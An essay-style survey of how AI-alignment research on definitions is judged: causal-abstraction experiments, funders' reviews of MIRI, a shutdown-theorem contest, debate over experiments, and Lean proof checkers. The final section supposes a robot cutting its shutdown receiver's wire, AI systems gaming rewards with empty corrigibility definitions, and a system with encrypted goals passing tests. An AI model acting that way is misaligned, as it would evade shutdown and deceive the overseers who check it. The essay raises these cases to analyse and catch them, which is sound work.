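We declare that the first coordinate stores the first coin. Replacing its value in the heads–heads run with its value from the tails–heads run gives (3, 1), a combination that no input produces. The map can therefore send (3, 1) back to any unused internal state, and we choose one from which the network answers "different". We choose states for the other eleven mixed pairs in the same way, and the network passes every test.

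Now suppose someone proposes that the network stores the *second* coin. The same swap should then leave the answer at "same", since the second coin is heads in both inputs. We map (3, 1) to a state that gives that answer, adjust the other pairs, and the network passes again. The network is the same in both cases, so only the map distinguishes the two algorithms.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

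1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always give different internal states.
3. Every answer is reachable from some state in each layer, with enough spare states to choose from.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a standard kind of language model before training, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail, but they cite evidence that language models can in practice produce nearly every output.

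Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem covers only algorithms for tasks the network can do. It still implies that, with unrestricted maps, causal abstraction shows only that a network gives the right answers. This defeats the purpose of the interventions, which researchers introduced to distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers.

### Networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem. They first trained small networks to compute $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, which is true when both pairs of vectors are equal or both are unequal. One proposed algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, its score dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two equalities there in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, its score was nearly perfect in every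 layer, and the apparent finding disappeared. Even in untrained networks, the algorithm scored over 80 percent with the most complex map.

The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin. Bob gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and picks the answer accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect scores throughout that model's training. The score was 100 percent for models of all four sizes with random weights.

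These random models are not really counterexamples to the definition. Causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers when nobody intervenes, and a random model fails this requirement. It can still score 100 percent because the score counts only runs with a swap, where the map can influence the output. Swapping a sentence's internal state with itself would change nothing, so the model would give its usual wrong answers. Checking ordinary runs as well is therefore enough to reject the random models, but it wouldn't help distinguish two algorithms in a network that does solve the task.

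One more experiment tests exactly that. For three statements $p$, $q$ and $r$, the formulas

$$(p \text{ and } q) \text{ or } (q \text{ and } r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q \text{ and } (p \text{ or } r)$$

always have the same truth value, but they suggest different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the steps of the first formula in their second layer, and others to use those of the second, so they knew the right answer in advance. With linear maps, the algorithm they had trained in scored essentially 100 percent. The rival scored about 75 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference disappeared almost completely.

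### Which maps to allow

That last result is the best evidence for restricting the maps to linear ones, since only the linear maps identified the right algorithm. In the language models, the linear map's score also roughly followed the model's ability during training. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

The restriction can also produce false negatives, if a network stores something in a way that no linear map can isolate. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence for non-linear storage, including a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) counts such features as linear but multi-dimensional. This description seems better here, because a circle lies in a plane, and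 a linear map can isolate the plane and swap both of its coordinates. The paper reports that no pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do something similar. It also mentions neuroscientists who think arbitrary linear maps are already too permissive.

Another option is to allow any map but require it to work on new material. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the random model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 percent and the linear one did reasonably well. This test requires a choice of what counts as new, but no prior assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues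 ran it with only one algorithm, so it is unclear whether it can distinguish two algorithms for the same task.

One could also penalize complicated maps. The map in the proof needs a separate entry for every mixed pair, or 999,000 entries for 1,000 inputs, whereas a map that really locates a variable should have a short description. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and proposed several penalties without settling on one. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule either. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise investigating the trade-off case by case.

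## How funders and peer reviewers have judged such work

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had to decide how much money to give MIRI, whose main products were theorems and definitions. It found the work especially difficult to evaluate, so it arranged an unusually detailed review. MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best recent work. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight external reviewers assessed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda behind the papers.

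Both groups thought most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It would have recommended $1.5 million a year for two years if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. MIRI (2016) also described the reviews as generally negative.

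Four of the five results were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. For example, if you haven't computed the trillionth digit of pi, 1/10 seems a reasonable probability that it is a 7, although mathematics alone determines the digit. None of the five defined optimization, goal-directedness, agency, corrigibility or abstraction, but a reviewer of the work on logical uncertainty has to judge whether a formal condition captures "reasonable", which is the same kind of problem as judging whether one captures "agent".

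### Questions and forecasts

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reproduces Open Philanthropy's plan for the reviews. External reviewers would assess how reasonable the arguments were, how novel the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved understanding of the subject. The advisers would judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, and how much the risk from AI would fall with more work like this. The plan included no explicit question about whether a definition captured the concept it was meant to define.

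Before the reviews, Soares estimated the chances that an external reviewer would call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | One "not extremely impressed", one unexcited by the problems |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds very little; gaps in the proofs |
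| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed (including the advisers) |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, lukewarm reviews give a funder very little evidence about the work. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 80 percent of real advances and 90 percent of failures. A funder who starts out 50 percent confident that the work is a real advance should still be 47 percent confident after a lukewarm review. A favorable review would raise that confidence from 50 to 67 percent. However, someone whose work was worthless could make the same prediction about reviewers.

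Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in advance that reviewers should not judge such work by how difficult it looks. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. Reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would, he expected, think they could have come up with those ideas too. He counted even the original version of utility indifference as progress because, although it failed completely, its failure showed that there was a problem to solve.

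He seems right that difficulty shouldn't count. The formula for mutual information fits on one line, and it would be no better if it took 40 pages to derive. But a reviewer who ignores difficulty needs some other criterion, and it is easy to say of any failed proposal that it "clarified the problem". There is better evidence that utility indifference did so, because people found specific counterexamples to it that later proposals had to deal with.

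### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers wanted to see the formalism applied. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" asked for natural examples in which its algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones didn't. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered one from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. There are infinitely many of these axioms, and some earlier methods treat them as independent. If each had probability 0.9, the probability that the first 100 were all true would be about 0.00003, and the probability that all of them were true would be 0, so such a method can't reason about arithmetic.

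The external reviewer of the paper on HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, similarly complained that the paper was motivated by programs that update themselves but didn't work through an example of one. Soares agreed with this too, and said a follow-on project had been progressing slowly.

Computing time was another recurring objection. The algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" goes through all possible proofs, and there are about $10^{30}$ strings of just 100 zeros and ones. Soares replied that he wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe something no computer can do, so he considered an extremely slow algorithm an improvement. This is a good reply if the definition is meant to clarify ideal reasoning, as Shannon's description of chess clarified ideal play. But the definition doesn't help someone find out whether a particular system reasons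 well today.

One adviser pointed out that the conditions in "Inductive Coherence" concern only long-run behavior, so a system can meet them and still report certainty about something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation. The adviser thought such a system might be dangerous, while one that missed some patterns but reported its uncertainty could be perfectly safe. Soares answered that he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. That explains why he studied the conditions, but the adviser's counterexample still applies if anyone uses them as a test of safety.

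The adviser mentioned *double Q-learning* as an example of more promising research. Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, tends to overestimate the value of its options. If two actions are both worth 0, and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher of the two estimates averages 0.5. Double Q-learning corrects this bias, and people can measure the improvement. Soares thought other machine learning researchers would do that kind of work without MIRI's help.

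Reviewers also asked what was wrong with existing methods. One asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" didn't use a standard forecaster that weights experts by how well they have predicted so far. Soares pointed to an example in the paper where this fails because one fair coin decides a long run of outcomes. If the coin lands heads and settles 20 outcomes, the forecaster counts them as 20 separate successes for the expert who always says heads, and rates that expert about a million times better than one who correctly says 50 percent. Soares accepted that the paper's notation was more unusual than it needed to be.

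The same reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. One step applied a bound that holds for fixed quantities to a random quantity, where it can fail. For example, after any fixed number of fair coin tosses, the chance that heads are ahead is at most 1/2, but if you keep tossing until heads are ahead, the chance that they are ahead when you stop is 1. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

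The reviewers did more than check proofs. One asked why the properties in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones to focus on, which is what a reader of a new definition should ask. An adviser later wrote that people can't assess a definition apart from the theory it supports. Someone replied that the right definition sometimes makes an answer obvious without much theory.

The evidence is still limited, because the public reviews cover only three papers. MIRI chose them and, at the funder's request, favored work by newer staff. Soares thought the most interesting thing about two of them was how they related. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements and the other how to learn patterns from experience, but the simplest methods for each were incompatible. A reviewer who saw only one of the two papers could hardly have noticed this incompatibility.

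### One enthusiastic review

The attempt to combine the two led to "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. It was the fifth result in the funder's review, but only Dewey and Christiano assessed it because MIRI had asked for confidentiality until publication. The paper's main contribution is a definition, and the argument for it is that many desirable properties follow from one condition.

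The definition of a *logical inductor* treats a probability as a price. If a system gives a statement probability 0.2, anyone can buy or sell a ticket at 0.2, and the ticket pays 1 if the statement is true. The system is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a system keeps giving probability 0.2 to "this digit of pi is a 7" for digits it hasn't computed yet. If 7s turn up a tenth of the time, a bettor can sell one ticket, wait for the answer and sell another, gaining 0.1 per digit on average. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making this mistake forever.

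Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors also come to respect logical relations between statements, so one condition achieves what the two earlier papers did between them. By the third test, this is good evidence for the definition. But the adviser's false positive remains, because changing a system's probabilities on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether it qualifies. A system that claims certainty about everything for its first billion days can still be a logical inductor.

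Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The funder said this was largely because "Logical Induction" had received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the wider field. It hadn't previously found a comparable researcher so excited about MIRI's work. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, and it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it skeptical, but it now had a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

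How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on how many people the funder asked. If each reviewer had a 10 percent chance of loving worthless work, the chance that at least one of ten would love it would be 65 percent. A philosopher of science complained that Open Philanthropy should have based its decision on a panel, and asked for the reasoning behind it. Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the most influential review of a definition in this field was based on the definition, the proofs or a general impression of talent.

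### Grants to people

Other funders have said openly that they judged the researcher more than the formula. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave Alex Turner $30,000 while he was working on *impact measures*, formulas for how much an AI system changes the world, which developers could use to penalize side effects. Oliver Habryka evaluated the grant and thought this work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because of how Turner approached research, and because people whose judgment he trusted were excited about it. Without their support, he would probably not have recommended it, or would have recommended less money.

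Turner publicly asked what lay behind this pessimism, and suggested that the problem might be intractable or that even a complete solution might not help. Christiano had raised a doubt of the second kind. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world change faster than people could follow, and wondered in what sense such a disaster would involve more "impact" than the help people wanted from AI. This objection concerns the choice of target concept, so it could apply even to a formula that matched everyone's intuitions about impact.

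The same team of grantmakers later supported Turner again. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund cites his formal definition of power-seeking, along with experimental work on steering models, as evidence of an excellent track record. Funders can reasonably choose grants based on the researcher, since nobody knows which definitions will succeed, and a researcher who abandons a bad formula may find a better one. Readers therefore shouldn't count such a grant as a favorable review of the definition.

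### A prize for theorems about shutdown

AI Alignment Awards based its shutdown contest on a problem from the 2015 paper on corrigibility. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $75,000. This contest and a companion contest on goals that generalize wrongly drew 118 entries in total, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, which Akash posted in July 2023. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for an early version of his theorems and his proposed solution. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two plausible requirements on an agent conflict.

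One of Snyder's requirements is that when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility. The other is that if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the chances of shutdown. An agent that broke the second rule would be willing to give something up to make shutdown more or less likely. Four actions are enough to show the conflict:

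| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The agent prefers A to B and C to D under the rule about equal chances. It prefers B to C and D to A under the other rule, because B and D are each 1 unit better in both cases. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A.

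Soares, who judged this entry, expected the result to help people analyze proposals by asking which requirement each one gives up and why. For example, utility indifference ranks actions by their normal utility when nobody presses the button, so it puts D first, then A, B and C. It respects the rule about sacrificing utility to influence shutdown, but it prefers D to C even though D has the same chance of shutdown and an expected utility 7 units lower. People who found utility indifference attractive may not have noticed that they were accepting this preference.

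The judges were less interested in whether formulas fit their targets. John Wentworth thought the proposal in another winning entry, a mathematical framework for how systems acquire the wrong goals, wasn't particularly promising, but he praised its author for understanding part of the problem unusually well. In their published comments, no judge tests a definition on an intuitive case or offers a counterexample. The comments are only a few sentences long and cover only winners, so the judges may well have done this in private. In public reviews of single proposals, such as Soares's review of Wentworth's work on abstraction and the later review of Flint's essay on optimization, the reviewers tested the definitions much harder.

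The contest also assumed that corrigibility was the right target. In a comment on Akash's post, Ryan Carey argued that corrigibility isn't quite what a safety guarantee needs, and recommended the definition of shutdown instructability that he and Everitt were about to present at a conference. Even a perfect solution to the contest's problem could have left his objection unaddressed.

### The dispute over experiments

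In 2025 Alex Altair wrote that he found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his research on agents. *Agent foundations* explains that powerful artificial agents don't exist yet, and that building one just to study it would be too dangerous. Altair didn't think existing AI models displayed what he was trying to understand. He believed that his own experience and conversations with other researchers already gave him enough information about agents, but that he lacked the right mathematics.

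His main comparison was with computation. Once people had the right definition, they could answer important questions by proof alone. They invented general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

The critic who wrote the longest reply objected that Altair already had two kinds of agent to study, humans and current AI models, and asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first really dangerous system if it explains nothing about either. The critic also thought Altair lacked crucial information about how far the systems people worry about resemble agents at all. Humans seem to fit the description only in some respects.

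The critic added that computation may have been a lucky case, since people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Even with computability theory, people need experience to learn where it applies. For example, an algorithm that takes $10^{100} \times n$ steps on an input of size $n$ counts as efficient in theory but is far too slow to use.

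A defender listed ideas that came largely from thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be a kind of irregular crystal. Most experiments lead nowhere too, so a high failure rate isn't an objection to theory alone. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because scientists later checked them against observations and discarded the ones that failed. Both can be right, because a researcher can come up with a definition without an experiment, but someone eventually needs observations to find out whether it describes anything.

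Altair then narrowed his claim, saying that by "experiments" he had not meant every kind of contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched the world, and that he would look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims. After more than three years, he didn't yet have such a theory. He also said he wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which is close to what his critics were asking for.

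One commenter offered a prediction of this kind. He had expected language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at continuing sequences generated by random computer programs, where short programs are more likely than long ones, and apparently they did. He called the connection to theory very loose, and the prediction concerns learning more than agency, but the example shows that a theorist can learn something from an existing model.

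Another commenter doubted Altair's claim that Turing had been trying to build better computers. As far as the commenter remembered, Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, and engineers later found his definition convenient. Altair welcomed the correction.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the definitions of optimization disagree about cases such as a ball rolling into a valley. By 1937 mathematicians had shown that Turing's definition of computation and two others, which looked quite different, picked out exactly the same functions. That agreement was strong evidence, without any experiments, that they had found something real. Experiments are more valuable when there is no such agreement. For instance, Sutter and colleagues' experiments on trained networks showed that linear maps could identify the right algorithm where unrestricted ones couldn't, which their theorem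 didn't establish.

### Proof checkers and mathematics written by AI

A sympathetic commenter on Altair's post imagined that whiteboards, a lot of paper and Lean code might be enough to understand agents. People write definitions and proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. AI systems can write such proofs too, and if Lean accepts one, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the system that wrote it.

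A proof checker would have helped with some of the objections from 2016 but not with others:

| Objection | What a proof checker could do |
|---|---|
| A bound for fixed quantities is applied to a random one | Reject the step |
| A standard forecaster would do as well | Verify a proof that it fails on some example |
| The algorithm is too slow | Verify a bound on its running time, but not whether the time matters |
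| The definition allows unjustified certainty | Verify that it does, but not whether this is unacceptable |
| There is no natural example | Nothing |

The paper on HOL led to a small disagreement that rechecking its proofs could not have settled. The paper was about a proof checker and used one, and its external reviewer found the work technically impressive. But the advisers doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed, because they didn't expect such systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. Soares replied that rules of thumb won't work well if they approximate something that doesn't work.

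Suppose someone defines a robot as corrigible if it shuts down after every shutdown command it receives. A robot that has cut the wire to its receiver gets no commands, so it satisfies the definition automatically. A correct proof of this in Lean would take only a line or two.

Empty definitions become more dangerous when AI systems write the definitions as well as the proofs. If developers reward a system for producing a definition of corrigibility and a proof that their robot meets it, an empty definition is often the easiest way to succeed. A longer and more impressive proof doesn't make this less likely. Reviewers who used to spend their time checking the algebra should now probably spend most of it examining the definitions.

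The same tools can also help find bad definitions. An author could write down 20 intuitive cases, including the robot with the cut wire, before choosing a formula, and then ask an AI system to prove whether the formula applies to each. Lean would check the proofs, and the reviewer would only have to compare the 20 verdicts with common sense and check that the formal descriptions match the cases. People would still have to think of the cases. If all 20 were about shutdown buttons, an obedient system with encrypted goals could pass every one.
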